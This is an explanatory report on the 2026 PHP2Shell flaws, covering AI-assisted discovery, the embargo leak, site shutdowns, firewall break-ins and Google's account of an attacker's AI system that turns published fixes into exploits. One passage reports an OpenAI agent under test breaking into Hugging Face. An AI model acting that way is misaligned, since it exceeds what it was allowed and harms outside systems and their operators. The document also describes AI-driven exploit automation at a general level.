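The React team fixed its flaw within four days of hearing about it. PHP's maintainers needed ten weeks to fix two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, and the news leaked two days before they planned to publish. On 21 October 2026, governments and companies in several countries switched off their own websites, mostly as a precaution. People had used AI models to help show how dangerous the flaws were because they wanted to get PHP fixed.

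### What "70% of websites" means

PHP is a programming language from 1994. When someone opens a page on a PHP site, the server runs PHP code that collects the data and builds the page. Wikipedia, the Internet Archive and all WordPress sites use PHP.

*AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) warned that the flaws could "take down 70% of the internet". That overstates the W3Techs figure, which covers only websites "whose server-side language is known", as *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) notes. The internet also includes much more than websites, and the figure counts a forgotten blog the same as Wikipedia. Even with these limits, it covers millions of sites.

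The flaws were in PHP itself, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code was secure, as The Hacker News pointed out. React2Shell could not affect the primary school's website, but these flaws put it at risk, and only its hosting company could install the fix.

### A suspicion from 2024

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays developers to work on the language, gave an account of the flaws in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published the day it announced the fixes. According to that account, in 2024 PHP had its first external security audit in years. While fixing one of the problems from that audit, a Foundation developer noticed signs of another in the way PHP manages memory. Somebody suggested how an attacker might use it, but nobody found a way that worked, and problems with clearer effects took priority.

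The security team tried to repair the memory flaw. One option would have broken existing programs, another might have given attackers a new way to knock sites offline, and a third required changes to many extensions, which are add-ons that other people maintain (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called this "a structural failure" and blamed both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

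Some news reports simplified this story. Greig (2026) wrote in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's officials had decided against acting in 2024. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the bugs of 2024 went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. According to the Foundation, the team had no proof that the flaw was exploitable but kept trying to fix it, and couldn't agree on how. The Foundation is describing its own side's conduct, but its account is probably honest because months of indecision are embarrassing to admit.

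Log4j's maintainers also missed an early warning, in 2016, but they could have acted on it by changing one default setting. The PHP repair was far harder, which makes the delay easier to forgive. Still, the PHP team could have chosen an imperfect repair in 2024 and improved it later. It has since begun to make decisions by majority.

### What AI did and what people did

Earlier in 2026 the Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. It credits a later series of reports, not that scan, with revealing how serious the memory flaw was. Those reports began after PHP joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models.

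Calif, a security firm, started auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July. Soon afterwards it emailed Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, to ask for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Calif's formal report arrived on 11 August. The flaw allowed remote code execution, and its root cause was the problem from 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August.

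OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw, and that Wiz discovered both flaws independently. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, calls the finding one of AI's most consequential security discoveries to date. That seems fair, but "discovery" needs qualifying for the memory flaw, which a person had noticed two years earlier. AI helped researchers turn that suspicion into a working attack. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, quotes Wiz's researchers, who described the necessary chain of steps as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". "Discovery" may be the right word for the second flaw, since the Foundation mentions no earlier sighting of it.

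The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* contrasts two weeks of AI-assisted work with a two-year-old bug that had "stumped human developers". This comparison is unfair because Calif's staff were trying to attack PHP, while the developers had many other responsibilities and did not spend two years doing so. Greig reports that Calif credited another researcher with first finding the flaw and developing an exploit. It is therefore hard to tell from outside how much of the work the model did and how much the researchers did.

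It is clearer who did what in the repair. PHP's security team used AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but the Foundation says that "a person makes every call and works on every patch". OpenAI also says that PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. OpenAI's staff, Wiz, Cloudflare and others contributed research, technical help and coordination, and prepared protections that they could switch on when the news came out.

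OpenAI said that "to our knowledge, frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did". The company sells the models in question, but the public evidence fits its claim. The earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws came more than two months after Calif's report. Amazon recorded it four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). However, an attacker who had used the flaws sparingly for years might have left no trace.

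### Why the repair took ten weeks

Calif reported a serious flaw 12 days after starting its audit. The public fix came 71 days after that report, compared with 16 days for Log4Shell and four for React2Shell.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the main dates for the memory flaw. The PHP security team opened a private advisory on 27 August and a proposed fix on 25 September. The final version of the fix is dated 18 October, three days before the release. It modified 390 files, because code throughout PHP relied on the behaviour the team had to change. Nearly every request to a PHP site uses that code, so a mistake in the fix could have broken a huge number of sites that no attacker had visited.

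Calif's report ended the argument about whether the trade-offs of 2024 were worth facing, though the trade-offs remained. From 11 August the fix was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. PHP's security team, which *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes as a small group of volunteers and contractors, also had other reports to handle. Between 1 July and mid-October it published 15 CVEs and had to read over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated earlier ones or described problems nobody could reproduce.

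The fix also had to reach servers. Many server owners get PHP from a Linux distribution or a hosting company, each of which has to build and test its own package. The maintainers wanted these packages ready when the fix came out, so they had to tell many people in advance. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo.

It is very hard to keep a secret among 100 organisations. If each has a 1% chance of letting it slip, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

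1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To bring this down to about 10%, each organisation would have to cut its chance of a slip from 1% to 0.1%. The 1% is only an illustration, but it shows that an embargo of this size can easily fail even if nearly everybody behaves well.

AI creates another way for a secret to get out, because a small hint may now be enough for someone to find a flaw independently. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises an account by Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built, security-checked software. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the memory flaw itself, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic request to look for bad vulnerabilities. The next day it received the full details and confirmed that some of its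 findings matched.

This is Lorenc's own account, and Chainguard's tools and experience may have mattered more than "basic" implies. But if the account is even roughly right, PHP's maintainers could not have kept the flaw secret for much longer once outsiders knew where to look. A criminal with the same hint and a similar model might also have found the flaw in a night.

### The leak of 20 October

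The maintainers planned to publish on Thursday 22 October. Constantin, Krebs and Barnes give the times of the main events that overtook the plan:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers start to circulate on forums and social media |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare switches on firewall rules against the flaws |
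| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fixes |

Very little leaked at first. The messages contained the CVE numbers, the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 out of 10 (the real score was 9.2), but no technical details. One source was a post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user later apologised. They had wanted to warn others who follow PHP's release schedule and said they hadn't known about any embargo.

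watchTowr, a security company, did know. It publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and posted both CVE numbers, while remarking that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday", according to Daubois. A rumour on a forum had now become something that every security team in the world had to take seriously.

That evening PHP's maintainers published their own notice. They urged users to prepare to upgrade and brought the release of the fix forward by a day. An immediate release would have let attackers study the changes while many users had no easy way to install the fix, because distributors were still packaging it. Log4j's maintainers also brought their release forward after a similar leak in 2021.

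Calif's video, which showed the firm's exploit working against real targets, did more damage than the forum post. Calif deleted it, but copies kept circulating, and the Foundation says the video "accelerated development" of other exploits. The Foundation saw several of these appear on Tuesday evening but had found none that worked by the time of the release. Calif's own exploit did work, but the firm hadn't published the code.

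Early news reports also gave poor advice on protection. Daubois, who is on the PHP security team, compared the rumours with the official advisories. The most popular advice was to change one particular setting, which helped only against the second flaw. None of the articles he had read mentioned the temporary measure that the advisory for the first flaw recommended most strongly. As with the fake React2Shell exploits, an administrator who followed the popular advice could easily have believed that a vulnerable server was safe.

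### Was Chainguard right to go early?

Chainguard and other distributors had received the fix in advance, but Chainguard released its fixed versions of PHP more than six hours before everybody else. The Foundation complained that "any attacker could now study the fix in binary form" while other users waited, and that Chainguard had disregarded weeks of work by many parties.

Lorenc apologised for the extra stress but defended the decision. He said his company had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort, and that much about the coming fixes was already public. He also said that by Tuesday night several other security vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that situation, and pointed out that anyone, not only customers, could download Chainguard's versions.

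Adermann replied that "there were no confirmed exploits", only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. He and Lorenc also disagree about whether Chainguard warned anyone. Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately, while Adermann says Chainguard acted "without any communication with the PHP team". These accounts could both be true if the message went to a channel that PHP's maintainers weren't watching. Neither man says exactly who was told, or when.

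Barnes sides with the Foundation. He argues that if reports of probing can end an embargo, no embargo will ever last, because somebody is always probing. That argument is a little too strong, because people don't usually probe for a flaw that is supposed to be secret. The attempts were therefore a sign that the embargo was failing. Amazon later reported an attempt from about 17 October, which also suggests that Lorenc was right to worry about attackers with a head start.

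But his worry was a reason to ask the whole group to release sooner, and the group had already moved the date once. By acting alone, Chainguard protected the people who could switch to its software that morning, but everyone else had to wait while any attacker who noticed the new files could compare them with the old ones. There is no evidence that an attacker used those six hours, though that was partly luck.

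In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) considers the disclosure process in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies until it broke down "at the moment of truth". Whittaker, writing nine days after the release, thought that the embargo had largely held and had probably prevented many break-ins. The group kept the details from the public for ten weeks, and the leaks on the last day didn't include a working exploit. Whittaker also thought "we got lucky", because the flaws were difficult to exploit. If they had been easier, the first few messages on 20 October might have given attackers enough information to write an exploit.

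The participants don't deserve equal blame, because the Hacker News user had made no promise to anyone, Calif made a mistake, and watchTowr and Chainguard acted deliberately. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for future cases, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### Who went offline

Website owners who heard the news on the evening of 20 October had no patch to install. Some relied on a firewall, and others switched their sites off.

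Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that several governments took websites offline before the fixes came out. They included agencies in the Netherlands and Finland, according to a Reuters report that Forlini cites. Greig also points to announcements from Rijkswaterstaat, which runs the Dutch national roads and waterways; CNIL, the French data protection authority; and the Charité hospital in Berlin. Nintendo and the OBS Project, which makes free software for recording and streaming video, also took services offline.

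Greig writes that hundreds of websites shut down, and Scribner that dozens did. Owners had no general duty to report a shutdown, so both figures are probably impressions based on public announcements, and the true number could be much higher. Even several thousand would be a tiny fraction of the sites that use PHP.

The length of the outages is even less certain. Scribner says sites went down "briefly" while their owners installed the fix. The Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, was still offline when Fortune published Forlini's article, nearly five hours after the release. How quickly a site could return depended partly on how well its owner knew the hosting stack. According to InfoQ, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had arrived. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the security company Detectify,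 told Greig that the job was "an afternoon of updates" for those who knew where all their PHP was running.

*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these outages don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. Somebody who found a ministry's website offline that Wednesday couldn't easily have known this.

Official advice varied too. Reuters reported that an EU agency had warned that websites might need to go offline while PHP prepared its fixes. In the United States, the FBI's cyber division and the National Security Agency urged organisations to update, and CISA called for immediate patching. Germany, Britain, Japan and Australia also issued warnings. The EU and US positions are closer than they look, because updating was useful only after 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. Forlini describes the message that accompanied the release as combining the two: install the fix immediately, or take the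 site down until you can.

### Precaution and the people who had no say

A site owner can compare the cost of an outage with the expected cost of a break-in. Going offline makes sense if

probability of a break-in > cost of the outage ÷ cost of a break-in

Suppose a local council loses £500 for every hour its website is down, and a break-in would cost it £500,000. If it closes the site on Tuesday evening and reopens 20 hours later, the outage costs £10,000. The council should do this only if it thinks the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 2%. If it instead stays online until the fix comes out, then closes for two hours to install it, the outage costs £1,000 and the threshold falls to 0.2%.

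The short closure is therefore much easier to justify, especially since the danger usually rises once a fix is public. Judging by the Foundation's account, the hours sites spent offline before the release probably prevented few break-ins, but the owners couldn't have known that on Tuesday night. They had no fix, and they had heard about a score of 10.0 and perhaps seen a video of a working attack.

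The council's calculation also leaves out most of the people affected. Much of the harm from an outage falls on residents who need to book an appointment or look up a deadline, and much of the harm from a break-in falls on residents whose records are on the server. Neither group chose PHP or had any say in whether to close the site. Often they are the same people, and most would probably rather lose a website for a day than have a stranger copy their medical or tax records, because the theft can't be undone.

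That argument is strong for a hospital or a tax office and weaker for a site with only public information. Such a site may still be worth closing, because an intruder could use its server to get into the rest of the organisation's network. But visitors then lose the information completely, and some may need it urgently. Owners could avoid much of that harm by putting up a plain page with phone numbers and the most important notices, which a web server can deliver without running PHP.

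Closing a site is also a useful precaution only if the owner can eventually make it safe to reopen. The PHP project released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but on 21 October it released none for version 8.1 or older. Owners using those older versions had to upgrade, find someone else to fix the version they had, stay offline or risk running the site without a fix.

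## The PHP flaws after the patch: who was attacked and who stayed exposed

By the end of October 2026, attackers had not broken into huge numbers of websites, although many people had expected them to once the PHP flaws were public. Attackers sent tens of thousands of requests meant to exploit the flaws, but investigators confirmed very few successes. The most serious known break-ins were on firewalls, devices that organisations buy to keep intruders out. The manufacturer had built PHP into them.

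### Five days of attempts

CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) has the most detailed figures for the first days, 21 to 25 October. Organisations run CrowdSec's web application firewall on their own servers, and the firewall reports to CrowdSec whenever it blocks a request that matches a known PHP2Shell exploit. Over the five days, 1,730 installations at 771 organisations in 73 countries blocked 10,073 such requests from 1,187 internet addresses.

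This method can't detect a break-in, because the firewall blocked every request it counted. It also misses any exploit that doesn't resemble a known one, so an attacker with a private exploit might not appear in the figures.

Half of the addresses sent a single request in five days, and 82% sent three or fewer. These figures imply that the busiest 18% sent over four-fifths of all the requests. The known techniques need several requests to the same server, but only 24 addresses sent ten or more to one installation. CrowdSec concluded that attackers were testing the flaws, not yet profiting from them.

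The number of new addresses peaked at 612 on Thursday 22 October. Of these, 405 appeared within five hours, and nearly three-quarters of them had attacked React2Shell in the previous 90 days. CrowdSec thinks that most of this burst was one operator's machines switching to a new target for a morning. They didn't come back, and from Friday to Sunday only about 130 new addresses appeared each day. At the same stage of the React2Shell attacks, the number of attacking addresses was still growing rapidly.

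The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, which runs decoy servers, saw traffic rise instead. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the lab had recorded over 50,000 requests from more than 600 addresses by the morning of 26 October. About a tenth of the requests arrived in a single hour that morning. The figures are compatible because CrowdSec was counting new addresses and the lab was counting requests. A few scanners sending more requests would raise the lab's count without changing CrowdSec's.

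### Why mass break-ins did not follow

The public exploits worked poorly. CrowdSec cites tests by the security company Sansec in which none of them worked on a default installation of PHP. VulnCheck, which had also sorted through the React2Shell exploits, counted hundreds of supposed PHP2Shell exploits on GitHub and considered very few of them genuine. The most successful one it described worked only on a single version of PHP in one particular setup.

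Good exploits existed, but their owners kept them private. Calif had one before the flaws were public. Another security firm, Trail of Bits, had one that its chief executive, Dan Guido, called "production-grade" and said worked on ordinary server configurations. If he is right, ordinary websites were safe mainly because an exploit took skill to write and those who wrote one didn't publish it. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, a security company, warned that it would be "a much bigger mess" if somebody used such an exploit against standard WordPress sites.

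Jake Knott of watchTowr told SC Media UK that the entire industry had spent a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", meaning using AI models to attack the flaws. Asked whether reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was happening, he answered with "a firm 'No'". This is some evidence that AI can't yet turn every serious flaw into a mass attack within days, but it is fairly weak, because criminals and responsible researchers both have good reasons to keep quiet if they succeed.

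### Confirmations and a retraction

News reports about PHP2Shell often used "exploitation" for both attempted and successful break-ins, which made it hard to tell how many attacks had succeeded.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) describes a suspicious request that reached one of OffSeq's decoys on the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix and two hours after Calif's video appeared. The decoys only imitate a server, so nobody could have broken into them. *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Recorded Future, 2026) noted on the evening of 21 October that the available reports did not confirm any compromises.

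On 23 October Unit 42 linked an attack on an unnamed European government agency to the PHP flaws. It withdrew the claim two days later in an update to its *Threat Brief* (2026). *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the explanation that the researchers had seen an attack involving a vulnerable PHP application and had assumed the intruder got in through the new flaws, but couldn't confirm it. This is an easy mistake to make because the flaws were so common that a large share of the web servers hacked that week would have had vulnerable PHP, however the intruder got in.

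Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, provided the first solid confirmation on 24 October. Attackers had run commands on his decoys, which were real PHP servers, and he could match each request to the command it started. He eventually recorded 35 such successes. He had set up the decoys to make the attack easier, so his results prove that attackers had working exploits but not that the exploits would work on a typical website.

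CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on Monday 26 October and gave federal agencies until Thursday to deal with them. Dream, an Israeli security company, published its report on the firewall attacks the same day. GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations by Thursday, according to Greig (2026) in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.

*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 30 October that no WordPress site had been a victim, although over 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected.

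### The attack on the firewalls

Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) is based on files that the attacker left behind, including logs of the break-ins. The attacker had taken full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, using the PHP flaws together with a second flaw, in Linux, called Fragnesia. Greig reports that 24 of the 25 were firewalls and that most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. The numbers fell steeply from one stage to the next:

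| Stage | Devices | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the internet | about 19,000 | |
| Kept after a first selection | about 5,000 | 26% |
| On the target list | 240 | 5% |
| Compromised | 24 | 10% |
| Attacked further | 2 | 8% |

On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only installed a backdoor for later use. The other two seemed to belong to a network affiliated with the US government. There the attacker obtained passwords, private keys, a map of the network and a full list of its users. One of these two firewalls crashed and never came back online. Dream couldn't tell how far the attacker had got but thought they probably still had access.

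Dream did not name the maker of the firewalls. On 28 October Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, warned that attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws in its products. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) suggested that these were the same attacks, because of the timing and because no other firewall maker had reported attacks. Arghire's later articles also connect the two.

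Dream called the campaign AI-assisted. On the attacker's systems, Dream found Claude Code and an AI hacking tool set up to use two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. But it had "no direct evidence" that AI had written the exploit or any of the roughly 40 scripts the attacker used after breaking in. It suspected AI because of the scripts' style and comments, the same weak kind of evidence investigators used for some of the React2Shell scripts. The installed tools make it likely that the attacker used AI for something. Dream didn't think the attack was fully autonomous, so AI's known role here is much smaller than in the PaperCut campaign.

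Dream sells AI security products and found the files with one of them, so it had a commercial reason to play up AI's role. But it admitted the gap in its evidence, which makes the rest of its report more believable. Its evidence for attributing the campaign to China is also limited, since it relies partly on the attacker's use of Chinese AI models, which people everywhere use. However, Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, thought the campaign resembled the work of a Chinese group he already knew of.

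### Was the attack indiscriminate?

The table makes the attack look highly selective, since nearly 99% of the devices the attacker found were not on the target list. Dream also described a "clear-cut focus" on government targets.

But Kfir Fleischer, Dream's vice president of cyber research, told Greig that the attacker ran "mass exploitation" against every suitable firewall in the four countries, found that two of the breached firewalls were government-related, and then concentrated on those. If so, the attacker first chose targets by country and equipment, and considered who owned them only after breaking in.

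Fleischer's account seems more convincing than the idea that the attacker targeted government from the start, because an attacker who only wanted government networks would have had little reason to put backdoors on 22 other firewalls. The attack was therefore indiscriminate within a narrow range. In the SolarWinds attack, spies also reached many organisations and followed up on a few. This attack reached only 24 firewalls, compared with thousands of networks in SolarWinds, but a larger share of the owners had a proven intruder.

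The attacker kept a way back into the 22 firewalls, so any of their owners could go from bystander to target if the attacker takes an interest in them. Each owner must assume that somebody had full control of the device that guards its network, and check everything behind it.

### Did AI find the flaws before attackers did?

Dream's report and the other findings after the release don't overturn OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws first, but they suggest that attackers were not far behind. Most of the activity before the fix doesn't help establish who found the flaws first. For example, CrowdSec blocked 17 addresses before the CVE records came out, but that was on 21 October, after the leak, so those attackers could have learned of the flaws from the news.

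The first reported attempts came before the leak, on 17 October, 67 days after Calif's formal report. They may not have been hostile, since about 100 organisations knew of the flaws by then and the earliest use of Log4Shell looked like a test. Dream's timeline of the firewall campaign begins earlier still, on 8 October. That date marks the start of the campaign's setup, and the attacker may have added the PHP flaws later. If the attacker was already working on the PHP flaws that day, they knew about them nearly two weeks before the public did, perhaps through their own research or a leak from one of those organisations.

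Even 8 October is 58 days after Calif's report, so OpenAI's claim survives.

However, finding the flaws first helped less than the 67-day lead suggests, because the repair took 71 days. If attackers had written a reliable exploit as quickly as the researchers did, they could have used it before PHP had a fix. To benefit from AI's discoveries, defenders therefore also need to speed up repairs.

### Buyers who had to wait for a second fix

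The PHP project's release on 21 October did not fix Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. Their owners had to wait for the company to put the repaired PHP into its own software, PAN-OS. That day Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-109618 Impact of Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) listed every version of PAN-OS as affected and gave no date for a fix. The company knew of no attacks on its products and rated the urgency as moderate. When it scored the severity, it assumed that an attacker could crash a firewall but couldn't read or change anything on it, yet within three days somebody had full control of 24 firewalls.

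Only some versions of PAN-OS had a fix by 26 October, and fixes for the rest were due by 30 October, according to Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026), a Japanese news report. So many owners had nothing to install on 23 and 24 October, when most of the attacks took place, even though the PHP flaws were officially n-days by then.

Palo Alto Networks had long advised customers to keep a firewall's management page off the public internet, which would have stopped most outsiders from reaching the flaw. Owners who ignored that advice deserve some of the blame, but the people whose passwords and records were on the network behind the firewall had no say in that decision.

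The second flaw, Fragnesia, took even longer to fix. CISA gave federal agencies until 31 October to deal with it, but *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) did not report a PAN-OS fix until 25 November. Agencies with these firewalls could close the attackers' way in by the October deadline, but could not fix the flaw that gave attackers full control once inside.

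Buyers of many other products first had to find out whether they were affected. Zorz (2026) reported in *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* that two other big makers of network equipment, Fortinet and Cisco, were still checking their products on 22 October. Four days later, Cisco's list included Expressway, which connects video calls, and Duo Access Gateway, which handles staff logins, and the company was still investigating several more products. Oracle published its own list on 25 October and added a backup product, Secure Backup, the next day. Alspach also mentions Oracle's Solaris operating system and several of its products for telephone companies. Few customers would expect backup software to contain PHP, a language for building websites, just as few had expected their booking systems to contain Log4j.

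### Small firms and their hosts

Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that large organisations with big security teams patch immediately, and that small and medium-sized businesses would suffer most. GuidePoint sells security services, but he is probably right about businesses that run their own servers.

A very small business may be better off than a medium-sized one because it can leave PHP to its hosting company, as the primary school does. According to the Spanish-language article *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (Blanco, 2026), a single hosting provider can have hundreds of thousands of domains on the same build of PHP. One competent technician there can protect all of them in an afternoon, including sites whose owners have never heard of PHP. But if the provider is slow to patch, all of them stay exposed, and the school can do little except ask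 questions or move its site.

### Old versions and misleading counts

End-of-life versions were a harder problem because the PHP project no longer repairs them. It made a partial exception for PHP2Shell by publishing repaired source code for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but no finished release. Somebody else had to build PHP from this code, test it and install it. cPanel and CloudLinux, two companies that supply software to hosting providers, did this for part of the shared hosting market. Owners who had built their own copy of PHP had to do the work themselves.

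Blanco gives figures from 28 October, taken from ZoomEye, a search engine for devices on the internet. They count servers that announce their PHP version in replies to visitors:

| Version | Servers announcing it | Finished fix from the PHP project |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 2,650,830 | No |
| 8.1 | 530,860 | No |
| 8.2 | 796,916 | Yes |

Over three times as many servers reported running PHP 7.4 as 8.2, the oldest version with a finished fix. A version number is a poor guide to whether a server is safe, so these counts don't show that 2.65 million servers were open to attack.

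Some of these servers were probably safe. When a company such as CloudLinux adds a security fix to an old version of PHP, the version number often stays the same. If the school's host had installed such a fix, a scan would still find version 7.4 and count the site as unrepaired. If hosts had repaired 40% of the 2.65 million servers in the first row, the scan would still count them all, though only about 1.6 million would be vulnerable.

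The scan also missed many servers, because disclosing a version is optional and security guides have advised against it for a decade. The servers that still disclose one are probably less carefully run than average, so they are not a representative sample. ZoomEye's figure also doesn't show how many websites are at risk, since one server may host thousands.

Owners who check their own servers can make the opposite mistake, because a list of installed software can show the repaired PHP while the server is still running the old one. CrowdSec warned that installing the repaired version has no effect on copies already running, so the server remains vulnerable until someone restarts them. Owners need to confirm both that the installed package contains the fix and that the server has restarted since.

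### Seventeen more flaws in November

Details of another PHP flaw became public on 23 October, two days after the first fixes. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported that the fix would not arrive until 19 November, so users spent 27 days without an official fix.

The November release repaired that flaw and 16 others. *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026) lists seven of the 17 as critical, with the same severity score as the October pair. One existed because an October fix was incomplete. Repairing software in a hurry carries this risk, though PHP's maintainers had little choice by then. Wiz, where Bar works, had seen no attacks on the new flaws by 19 November, and most of the critical ones affect only servers with unusual settings. Wiz recommended a routine upgrade rather than shutdowns like those in October.

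Even owners who had updated in October had to update again, and the protective measures that some had relied on did not cover all the new flaws. Bar lists no official fix for version 8.1 or earlier. Support for version 8.2 ends in December 2026, so the nearly 800,000 servers that were showing that version in October will soon stop getting official fixes too, unless their owners upgrade.

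## Google's November 2026 report: AI that turns published fixes into attacks

The 17 fixes that PHP released on 19 November protected everyone who installed them, but also showed attackers where the flaws had been. Three days earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had described an attacker's system that used several language models to study new security fixes for popular web applications, then write and launch exploits for the flaws. Google's researchers, who call the system exploit_agent, found it on a server that the attacker had failed to protect.

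Google publishes this report every quarter. In the September edition, Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets, according to Riley (2026), *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

### How much ran without a person

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage, but it quotes Google as saying only that attackers used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which are two of the steps in an attack. A person still had to set up the server and give it access to the models, and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data. *Google: "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived"* (Mancini, 2026) reports that AI threats have reached "Stage 5" on Google's own scale, in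 which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator.

Even the narrower claim describes something new, because with exploit_agent the release of a fix could trigger an attack before the operator had heard of the flaw. By contrast, the operator of the Bissa scanner used AI to improve the software that carried out the attacks, and the PaperCut attacker set AI agents to work on flaws already in the news.

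AI models under test have also harmed outside systems without a human attacker. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though Otto notes that the agent did not appear to be aiming at specific targets.

### What Google saw in real attacks

The server held stolen data, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted the web shells of rival attackers. The data suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Russian comments in the files suggested that the operator spoke Russian. Google did not name a group or a country.

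Google also did not say how many victims there were, as Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. There were evidently some, since Kelli Vanderlee, who helped write the report, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attacker had used language models all the way to "unauthorised access to organisations". But the stolen data alone can't show how many victims were breached through an AI-written exploit, because the attacker could also have got in by guessing passwords.

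In two other cases, attackers automated parts of their attacks with AI tools that anyone can download. One used CAIRN during a break-in at an American aerospace organisation. Another used a modified version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for weaknesses. Both tools were built for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report what they find.

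John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". The AI tools leave obvious traces and some of their exploits fail, so a security team that watches its network has a good chance of noticing them. These signs are little help to a small organisation without such a team.

Google also reported that criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI systems at the companies' expense, or sold access to others. Some companies were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. Google has not linked these thefts to exploit_agent.

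The evidence gives an incomplete picture of how attackers use AI. The report draws on Mandiant's work for hacked organisations, Google's tracking of attackers and the monitoring of Google's own services, according to Inside IT's *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (2026). Mandiant, a Google company, mainly sees victims who noticed a break-in and hired experts. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and the files behind the Bissa and Dream reports were found in much the same way. A more careful attacker with a similar system could have escaped notice. But Google also had a commercial reason to announce a new era, since it sells defensive AI tools and promoted them alongside the report.

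### Why a fix gives the flaw away

Suppose a software library for sharing files doesn't check whether a visitor has logged in. The maintainers fix it by adding the check. Anyone who compares the new version with the old one can see from the added lines that older copies show their files to strangers. Without the fix to study, an attacker would have had to search the whole library without knowing whether it contained a mistake.

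Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because there is a limited amount of material to read about a fixed flaw. Models can read a short set of changes and notes much faster than a person. Fixes are sometimes hard to interpret, though, as the many failed React2Shell exploits showed.

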